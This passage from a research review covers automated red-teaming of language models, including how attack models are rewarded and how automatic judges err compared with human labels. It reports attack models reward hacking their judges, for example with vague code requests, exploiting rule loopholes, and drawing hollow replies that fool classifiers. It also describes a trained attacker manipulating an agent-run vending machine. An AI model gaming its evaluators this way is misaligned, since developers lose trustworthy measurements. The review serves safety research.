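Other rewards are much coarser. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, trained an attack model, DialTree, to hold conversations of up to five turns. Their reward is 1 if any of the target's replies gets a harm score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They used a small safety classifier to produce the scores, partly for its speed, because the trainer scores many branches of every conversation.

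Counting a conversation as a success if any reply is harmful makes false successes more likely, because the classifier has up to five chances to make a mistake. It wrongly flagged 7.2% of the harmless texts in one benchmark. If it made mistakes at that rate, independently for each reply, 31% (1 − 0.928⁵) of conversations with five harmless replies would receive the full reward. On another benchmark it flagged 27%, which gives 79% by the same calculation. These figures aren't estimates of what happened in training, because the benchmarks test users' requests and mistakes within one conversation are unlikely to be independent.

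OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, uses different rewards for different tasks. When the target must follow an exact rule, such as never revealing a PIN, a program checks whether the target broke it. When the attack model tries to get a harmful answer, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. In both cases, an invalid attack gets no reward.

### How attack models exploited the rewards

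Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained attack models with two kinds of judge and saw more reward hacking with one of them. In their early runs, each attack model had one goal, and the reward came from a program in garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. When the goal was to obtain malicious code, the program checked only whether the reply contained code, because no program can reliably tell malicious code from ordinary code. The attack model learned to make a vague request for a script, which the target answered with some code. Attack models also sometimes copied the example in their instructions.

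Padmakumar and colleagues then switched to 15 goals. For each one, a large language model wrote a rubric of five yes-or-no questions. The attacks became more complex and specific, and the team found no significant reward hacking.

Padmakumar and colleagues reached this conclusion by reading samples and did not count cases. A vague request for a script is easy to spot, but a reply that satisfies the questions while being useless to an attacker is harder to recognise. They say that it usually takes a security expert to judge how dangerous a piece of code is. The switch also changed the number of goals and the instructions, not only the judge. A trick that works on one detector helps little with 14 other goals, so the variety alone might have reduced the hacking. A run with 15 goals and 15 detectors would have helped to separate the explanations.

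The Microsoft team used rubrics from the start but still had to add fixed rules. In conversations of several turns, their attack model often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the target. They now set the prompt score to zero if the attack text contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which are typical of an answer. The target could also avoid a bad grade by replying in another language, so its reward is now zero if the goal was in English and more than 30% of the letters in its reply are non-Latin.

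These rules resemble the ban on "nonetheless" that Roth and colleagues introduced, and they have similar drawbacks. They can penalize a legitimate attack that contains a numbered list, and an attack model can avoid them by answering the request in plain paragraphs. The first rule also removes only the prompt score, so a text that breaks it can still earn the larger reward for the target's reply.

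Wallace and colleagues added two filters to GPT-Red's harmful-answer tasks to prevent hacking. One rejects attacks that already contain the disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The reply to such an attack could get the rubric's highest harm score while telling the user nothing new. The other is the realism filter mentioned earlier. Both filters reflect judgements about which attacks are worth finding, which a rubric that grades only the reply can't capture.

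Program checks had loopholes as well. In one of GPT-Red's practice tasks, the target had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attack model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Few people would call this a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues report that their attack models commonly exploited such ambiguous cases, so even a completely consistent reward can differ from what its designers meant.

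### Testing with a different judge

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge DialTree's final attacks, rather than the small classifier that supplied the reward. GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Across 12 targets, the average success rate rose from about 37% before reinforcement learning to 81.5% after it. An attack model that had only learned the classifier's quirks would not have gained this much under GPT-4o. The two judges may still share some mistakes, such as rating a reply as harmful because it sounds alarming.

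To check GPT-4o, three of the authors scored 132 replies from 30 randomly chosen conversations. Cohen's kappa between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.747, higher than most of the agreement between people in the rating studies. But the sample probably included many plain refusals, which almost everyone would score alike. The success rate depends only on the replies that got a 5, and kappa for the whole scale doesn't show how many of those the authors also scored 5.

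NVIDIA's results also come from two kinds of judge. On new instructions for the 15 training goals, a larger language model applied the same rubrics and counted 85% of attacks as successful, up from 34% for the untrained model. On six new goals, garak's detectors counted 29%, up from 21%. A version trained against a different target reached 38%. Some of the difference between the two sets of results could come from attacks that exploited the rubrics, but the new goals would have been harder in any case.

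The detectors also made errors in both directions. Padmakumar and colleagues examined attempts to obtain malicious code that had been classed as failures and found many replies containing code the detector had missed, some of it in programming languages the detector did not cover. In other cases, the target refused the request but offered related code, which the detector counted as a success. A second judge is a useful check only if its own mistakes are fairly rare or at least well understood.

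GPT-Red's lead over human testers was measured on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same kind of target. This measures GPT-Red's skill at attacking scenarios someone else has described, not its ability to think of new ones. GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn attacks and on obtaining harmful answers, so the prompt-injection result may not carry over to those.

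For a few goals, the result hardly needs a judge. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real system. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had a new item worth more than $100 ordered and offered for 50 cents, and had another customer's order cancelled. Anyone can check whether a price has changed, so reward hacking is not a plausible explanation for these results. But this was only one system with three goals, and many of the failures that developers worry about, such as a misleading answer, can't be checked this easily.

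### Diversity collapse

Attacks can become alike even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a target has two real weaknesses. Attacks on weakness A succeed 90% of the time and attacks on weakness B 60% of the time, and the starting model tries each equally often. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the best mixture for the attack model gives each approach a share proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β)

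where ρ is the approach's starting share, r is its success rate and β is the price of drifting. With β at 0.1, weakness A gets e³, or about 20, times the share of weakness B, so 95% of the attacks will target it. With β at 1, the share is 57%, but the average success rate is lower. Every success is real in both cases, so nobody could call this reward hacking. The developer simply sees very little of weakness B.

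Reward hacking can also happen without collapse, if an attack model finds many different ways to fool its judge. The two problems need separate tests, since a model can score perfectly on one and still fail the other. Detecting reward hacking requires checking whether the successes are real, and detecting collapse requires comparing the successes with one another.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, has the best measurements of collapse. Tava gave the attack model a reward of 1 if a standard classifier classified the target's reply as harmful and 0 otherwise, and trained the target alongside it. At each checkpoint, the attack model wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test goals. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal and divided it by the distance for the untrained model, so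 100% means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

| Run | Diversity kept | Diversity kept, comparing attacks of similar length | Success on the first attempt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 4% and 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 0% and 58% |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 0% and 77% |

The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tended to have closer embeddings even before training, so some of the apparent loss is due to length. The third column is an attempt to correct for length, but its margins of error are wider.

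Diversity rose before declining in runs 1 and 2. It reached 141% of its starting level after one update to the attack model in run 1, and 166% after two updates in run 2. Stopping earlier would have kept more diversity, but with a lower success rate in two of the three runs. After eight of the twelve rounds, run 1 succeeded 92% of the time and had 67% of its diversity left, and its last four rounds brought no further gain.

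Embedding distance is also a poor measure of how many weaknesses the attack model has found. Tava used an automatic method to sort the successful attacks into seven broad strategies. By the end of run 1, one strategy accounted for 79% of the successes. In run 3, the same strategy accounted for 32%, and three others accounted for at least 17% each, although the two runs had kept almost the same diversity as measured by embedding distance. Nobody checked the strategy labels by hand, and they come from the same embeddings as the distances. Still, a developer would probably find the attacks from run 3 much more useful.

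Tava's experiment does not show what caused the narrowing. All three runs used the same reward and trained the target in the same way, so there is nothing to compare them with. Tava also stopped training after seeing that diversity had fallen below the study's threshold, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are. No person audited the successes, so the attack model may have moved towards a strategy that the classifier overrates, in which case the runs would contain some reward hacking as well as collapse.

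### Attempts to keep attacks varied

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, tried to prevent collapse by making the attack model's choice of words less predictable. One method added a bonus for unpredictable wording in the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of an attack, where the model usually settles on its approach. The attacks became modestly more varied by two automatic measures, but the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The researchers also read the attacks and found the same few strategies in different words. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. A second method, which balances the updates that make wording more and less predictable, left both variety and success almost unchanged.

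Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards novelty directly by penalizing attacks that resemble those in earlier batches. Beutel and colleagues later compared it with their own method, in which the attack model makes several attempts at the same goal and each new attempt earns more if it differs from the previous ones. The novelty score is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In one version, they first removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that only differences in style would count.

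Their results for unsafe replies, averaged over three runs of each trained model, were:

| Reward | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1% | 0.24 |
| Moderation classifier only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 69% | 0.08 |
| Classifier, rubric and similarity to an example attack | 89% | 0.11 |
| The same, with novelty across attempts | 86% | 0.15 |
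| The same, with novelty of style only | 79% | 0.14 |

Models trained using rewards with rubrics and examples kept more variety than those trained with curiosity, and the novelty reward added some more. No trained model came close to the untrained model's variety. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the general trade-off, because the curiosity runs had a spread of 42 points around the 69% and the comparison comes from the developers of the competing method.

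Rewarding similarity to an example attack may have increased variety more than the rubrics did. Each goal had its own example, and the reward was higher for attacks closer to it, so attacks on different goals were pushed toward different examples. When Beutel and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately, the example helped more than the rubrics. This is consistent with the attack model's tendency to ignore the rubric in that experiment.

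A diversity score is a proxy reward that an attack model can exploit. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make attacks look different, so they penalized length. They multiplied the scores for success, similarity to the example, novelty and length, so that the attack model could not sacrifice one to gain on another. They capped the length penalty at half the reward so that it would not dominate.

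Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results with a diversity reward, which rewarded the attack model for writing attacks unlike a fixed set from the untrained model. In one configuration, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on new goals, though slightly less often on familiar ones. In the configuration that had worked best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attack model almost stopped succeeding. They could not explain this and did not have the computing power to investigate. A more basic problem is that the reward compares new attacks only with the fixed set and never with each other, so an attack model could get the full reward by writing the same unusual text every time.

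Their models needed less help to produce varied attacks. Even without the diversity reward, successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and the more successful trained models also produced more varied attacks. Each set of instructions named a specific example of the goal and a way to approach it, and the attack model tended to follow both. Much of the variety therefore came from the instructions, so training could not remove it unless the attack model learned to ignore them. The Microsoft team suggests something similar for its own method, which used less varied instructions in training.

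DialTree gets variety by having the attack model write several alternative messages at each turn, each of which starts a new branch of the conversation. Guo and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between the resulting training conversations, where a lower score means more variety. The score fell from 0.55 with one message per turn to 0.16 with four, but rose to 0.27 with eight, when many of the messages were much the same. These figures are for the training conversations, not the finished model's attacks.

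Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against a single target. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model against several targets at once, including some that were very resistant to particular kinds of attack, so that no single approach worked on all of them. In one experiment with nine targets, many attacks that worked on one target failed on others, which suggests that the attack model had adapted to each.

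This approach needs no measure of novelty, so the attack model has none to exploit. The attack model must vary its attacks to succeed, as long as the targets have different weaknesses. If one attack worked on every target, the reward would not encourage variety. The evidence comes mostly from preliminary runs and from reading the attacks, without a controlled measurement like Tava's. Training against many strong targets also takes far more compute than adding a term to the reward.

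### Where people still come in

In these experiments, people decide what the judge should check for but don't score attacks during training. In the NVIDIA and OpenAI experiments with machine-written criteria, researchers chose the kinds of failure and wrote the instructions that a language model used to produce the details. Mistakes at this stage can waste a whole run. For some of NVIDIA's new goals, the automatically written instructions had drifted so far from the original goal that the attack model was attempting something the detector did not check for, and the success rate was zero before and after training. Padmakumar and colleagues concluded that people need to vet the descriptions carefully. This takes much less time than labelling. A person could read the 75 questions in NVIDIA's 15 rubrics in less than an hour, while rating the 36,864 attacks from just one of Tava's runs would take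 the 920 hours estimated earlier.

People also notice problems that don't show up in the scores. Beutel and colleagues read the curiosity-driven attacks and found them fairly uniform, even though they had a higher diversity score than those trained on the moderation classifier alone. The Microsoft team likewise found by reading its attacks that the wording was more varied but the strategies were the same. As in the experiment by Roth and colleagues, somebody had to notice each cheat before writing a rule or filter against it.

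Checking the final successes is sometimes very quick. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks written by people, the automatic grader counted one success, and a person who inspected it found that the grader was wrong. With thousands of successes, a developer can check a random sample. If a careful reader finds no false positives among 100 randomly chosen successes, the developer can be about 95% confident that false positives make up less than 3% of all the successes. This works only if the reader can recognise the mistakes. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human evaluation for their new goals, but did not use it because most of the goals involved computer code and evaluating them required specialised expertise.

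## Tests of automatic judges against human labels

Researchers can measure a judge's mistakes by having people label the same replies. Most of these comparisons concern jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. They test judges on a fixed set of replies, but the replies a judge has to score during training keep changing as the attack model changes.

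### The comparisons of 2024

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many judges at the time checked only whether the chatbot had refused, so a reply that agreed enthusiastically and then gave no information counted as a success.

To measure the problem, they paid five people to score each reply from 1 to 5 for how much it would help someone with a harmful goal. They rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and took the median. Their $2,500 budget covered 1,361 replies, or about 37 cents per rating. That is six times what Morris and colleagues paid, but these raters also had to look up facts.

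| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average error on all replies | Average error on replies people scored above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 with a scale for harm | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

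The last row is for the judge that Souly and colleagues designed. A language model classifies the reply as a refusal or not and rates how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply gets the average of the two ratings, so a vague reply scores low even if it isn't a refusal.

The moderation service has a smaller average error than GPT-4, yet it gave almost no credit to the replies that people found useful. The averages imply that people gave about three-quarters of the replies a zero, so a judge that gave every reply a zero would have an average error of roughly 0.2 while missing every success.

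Searching for refusal phrases also ranked the attacks badly. Its ranking correlated at −0.39 with the human one, so a developer who used it to choose attacks would tend to choose the worse ones. One reason, Souly and colleagues found, is that the jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals also tended to make the target less capable, even on harmless exam questions. Pushing a target not to refuse can therefore produce replies with little useful content, even when no one is trying to fool a judge.

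In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a different definition of success, counting any clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the resulting code would not run. This was to measure the target model's willingness separately from its ability. Their classifier for testing attacks agreed with human labels on 93.2% of replies, and a second classifier, for use while developing attacks, agreed on 88.6%. They kept the two separate because testing an attack on the measure it was optimised for "can lead to substantial gaming".

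*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each matched the majority vote more than 90% of the time. The benchmark uses Llama-3-70B to score entries, and to prevent overfitting, entrants may not use that judge in their own attacks or defences.

### Errors in both directions

Later studies often report agreement of about 90% too. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies and agreed with each other on 93.4% of them, while three language models agreed with the experts on 89% to 97%. For *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), people reviewed 1,584 attacked runs of web agents and agreed with the judge on 90.7%. These figures don't show whether a judge's errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes or successful attacks counted as failures.

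*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests a keyword search and GPT-4 against 100 replies labelled by three experts. Each missed 13.2% of the real successes, but the keyword search also counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

Hollow replies can also fool trained classifiers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge classed as compliance many replies that people had labelled refusals, and seldom made the opposite mistake. Under the human labelling rules, a reply that has the structure requested but none of the content counts as a refusal. A harmless equivalent would be a cake recipe with headings for ingredients and method but no quantities or instructions. The researchers added this rule after their first round of labelling, which shows that people can also easily overlook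 the question of how to class such replies.

Small general-purpose language models tend to make the opposite error and miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies from the HarmBench collection, each with three human labels. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the real successes, and people agreed with 84% of the successes it reported. The other three judges, all small language models, caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes, though people agreed with about 81% to 94% of those they reported. Gao did not tune the models' instructions, so better wording might have helped.

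The most extreme case is in *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), where an 8-billion-parameter model judged 900 replies and labelled none of them a success, yet agreed with a stronger reference judge on 78%. Most of the replies were refusals, which both judges recognised. The small model labelled useful answers as evasive when they took the form of a story or a historical account. Human labels on 89 of the replies gave a weighted success rate of about 28%, compared with 15% from the reference judge on the same replies. Weighting reduces the effective sample size to 33, so the margin of error on the human estimate is about 15 points either way. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label, which takes no extra work and would have immediately shown that this judge never labelled a reply a success.

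Larger systems can also miss many successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automatic setup of three evaluators with the research team's own labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The setup agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time but missed 23.6% of the real successes. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people on 91% of one target's replies but only 13% of another's. It had no false positives on the second target, so every disagreement there was a missed success. A developer who trains an attack model against several targets may therefore need to check the judge on each.

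Some replies have no clear label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132. The paper deliberately sampled many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so these proportions overstate the problem in ordinary output.

False successes lead to reward hacking. If a judge instead misses one kind of success, the attack model gets no reward for producing it, and the developer may never learn of the weakness.

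### Why high agreement is not enough for a reward

Agreement with human labels depends heavily on how many easy cases a collection contains. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two collections, one of 400 labelled replies and one of 330 whose collectors had removed all refusals. On the 330, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time. Only 73 of those replies were real successes, so a judge that classified every reply as a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The published precision and F1 score imply that the JailbreakBench judge classified about 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly.

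The best of the six, JADES, judged 95.2% of the same replies correctly and counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. It splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, which makes it harder for a reply with little substance to pass. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so their methods probably explain much of the difference between them.

Even a careful measurement of precision (the share of reported successes that are real) applies only to the mix of replies on which it was made. Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier. About 45% of the replies in that test were real successes, and the classifier wrongly counted about 16% of the others. If only 5% of an attack model's attempts really succeeded and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be

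0.05 × 0.974 / (0.05 × 0.974 + 0.95 × 0.16) = 0.24

The same classifier would then be wrong about three of every four successes it reported.

Training changes the mix much more, and shifts it toward the answers the judge scores highest. Suppose an untrained attack model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 900 draw refusals, 50 draw useful harmful answers and 50 draw hollow ones. The judge scores refusals 0, useful answers 0.7 and hollow answers 0.9, because the hollow ones sound confident and contain no caveats. It counts anything above 0.5 as a success, so it is wrong only about the 50 hollow answers and its accuracy is 95%.

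Now the developer uses the score as the reward, with a KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the formula from the earlier example of two weaknesses gives these weights for the attack model's best mixture:

refusals: 900 × e⁰ = 900
useful answers: 50 × e⁷ ≈ 54,800
hollow answers: 50 × e⁹ ≈ 405,200

Hollow answers now make up 88% of the output and useful ones 12%, with almost no refusals. The judge scores each reply as it did before, but its scores now give a success rate of nearly 100% and are correct for only 12% of the replies. With β at 1, the judge's accuracy would still be 89%, but 80% of the attempts would still end in refusal.

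Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, provide the largest set of human labels on replies that a judge had already accepted. They ran five attacks on four targets, kept the replies that a StrongREJECT classifier scored as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. The labelers judged 5,205 of these (78%) harmless. (One sentence in the paper swaps the percentages, but only this reading fits the counts and the distribution of scores.) The standard for harm was not especially strict, since instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

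One of the five attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which may partly explain why this result differs from the StrongREJECT classifier's excellent results in 2024. If a judge wrongly accepts one refusal in 1,000, then 10,000 refusals produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision.

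They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. The subset had few easy refusals left, so this result doesn't show how well the judges do on ordinary output. It is more relevant to a reward, because training would reinforce the replies that one judge has accepted.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

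Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict before training which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. They used math problems with whole-number answers, which a program can check, so they could see exactly when a judge had accepted a wrong answer. Whether the findings transfer to attack models is untested.

They trained a small language model with a judge's verdict as its only reward. They studied 14 patterns of worthless answer that earlier work had found some judges accept, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each pattern they measured two things before training. One was the judge's false-positive rate f, the share of 471 problems on which it accepted the pattern as a correct answer. The other was p, how often the starting model produced the pattern, which they estimated from 4,000 sampled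 answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded worthless answers per step, which they call exposure, is

exposure = 256 × p × f

In one run, 2.13% of the starting model's answers were claims of authority, and the judge accepted these 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. Another 0.59% were explanations with no actual working, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The model exploited the claims of authority first, even though the judge was less likely to accept them.

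The unmodified model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the data used to prepare the starting models, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated these rates among the patterns so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and three random seeds. Another nine used three other judges on hard problems only, and the last three were controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited if, in two consecutive tests, the share of answers that had the pattern, were wrong and passed the judge was at least five percentage points above its starting level.

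Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well each measure predicted it. The last column covers the 24 runs with the original four judges. It gives the chance that the measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern higher |
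|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy (lower taken as riskier) | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The last row is the most relevant to anyone choosing a judge by its agreement with people. Models did not exploit the less accurate judges more. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had made it from a judge that was 93.3% accurate, which the model exploited in only one run.

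All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, so when most answers earn no reward, an accepted trick is reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly as on the easy problems. An attack model facing a well-defended target may be especially prone to the same exploitation, because most of its attempts also fail.

In ten further runs, the researchers tested predictions they had recorded beforehand. In all six runs with only two planted patterns, exposure correctly predicted which one the model would exploit first. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure predicted correctly in three. Blocking the pattern exploited in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the model switched to another. Similarly, the attack model of Roth and colleagues began using new wording after contrast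 phrases were banned.

The 12 out of 12 result rests on narrow evidence. Those runs started from only three different models, all versions of one small model, and the researchers already knew all the patterns because they had planted them. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern followed, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

A developer of an attack model could still borrow the idea by having people read the attacks that the judge accepts from the starting model and sort the false successes by kind. The count of each kind estimates the product of p and f directly, without a list of known flaws. In the main runs, every exploited pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, which corresponds to about 30 accepted examples in 4,000 answers, so readers would be unlikely to miss a pattern that common.

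### Training an adversary against reward models

Some flaws are too rare in the starting model's output to find by reading it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes Adv-RM, a method that trains an adversary to produce them. The adversary targets reward models for ordinary assistants. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores text A above text B but a more trusted standard ranks B higher.

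Asking people for that verdict during training would be slow, so a second reward model takes their place. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second one, the adversary earns

R₁ − λR₂

provided that R₁ is above the average for an ordinary response to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, a text that scores 1 on both models earns −9, and a text that scores 1 on the first and −2 on the second earns 21. The adversary therefore looks for text that the first model likes and the second considers terrible.

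Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each text. Two large language models judged attacks on 128 prompts.

| Reward model under attack | Success rate according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% may mean that the texts also fooled the language-model judge. But part of the gap may come from a stricter rule, since a language model's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two texts were swapped.

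To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than the adversary's text. They did not ask people to label these pairs, because the attack succeeded so often. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the adversary no longer succeeded. According to automatic judges, assistants trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on conventional ones. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test would have barely shown the gain.

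The method took about three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversary's texts were too similar. It also cannot find text that both reward models overrate. A developer could apply it to the judge of an attack model, but marking the texts the adversary finds as bad without checking them would be riskier there, because a strange attack that one judge accepts and another rejects may be a real success.

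### Comparing the remedies

HarmBench and JailbreakBench recommend using a separate judge for testing. This keeps a developer from reporting exploited flaws in the training judge as progress, but it doesn't stop the attack model from learning to exploit them. A separate judge also helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, and Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges often failed on the same replies. When the other judges were all wrong about a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%.

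Combining several judges into an ensemble helps less when they make the same mistakes, as with a majority vote of human raters. Training will push an attack model toward the attacks that most of the judges wrongly accept. Schwinn and colleagues found no clear relation between the judges' average score and the human ratings.

Ensembles are more useful for choosing which texts people should read. In a simulated test in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the gap between two reward models' scores barely correlated with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05), but correlated strongly and negatively with the quality of the adversary's texts (−0.70). A large disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a person, but a small one is little evidence either way. Penalizing disagreement in the reward made training less stable than retraining on the adversary's texts did.

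Collecting fresh human labels on the attack model's current output is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on automatic judges having different flaws. Checking 200 accepted attacks at each of ten points in a run, with three 30-second ratings per attack, would take 50 hours of rating. Each check would estimate the share of false successes to within about seven percentage points, not counting errors from the raters' own mistakes. The developer can also retrain the judge on these labels, provided that some are kept aside for testing.

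Missed successes take more human labels to measure, because real successes may be rare among the attacks that a judge rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 100 of 1,000 attacks, of which 80 are real successes, and 2% of the 900 it rejects are real successes too. It has missed 18 of 98 real successes, or 18%. A random sample of 200 rejected attacks would contain about four missed successes, but could easily contain one or eight. A developer would find more of them by reading more of the attacks that the judge labelled evasive or scored just below its threshold, but would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.
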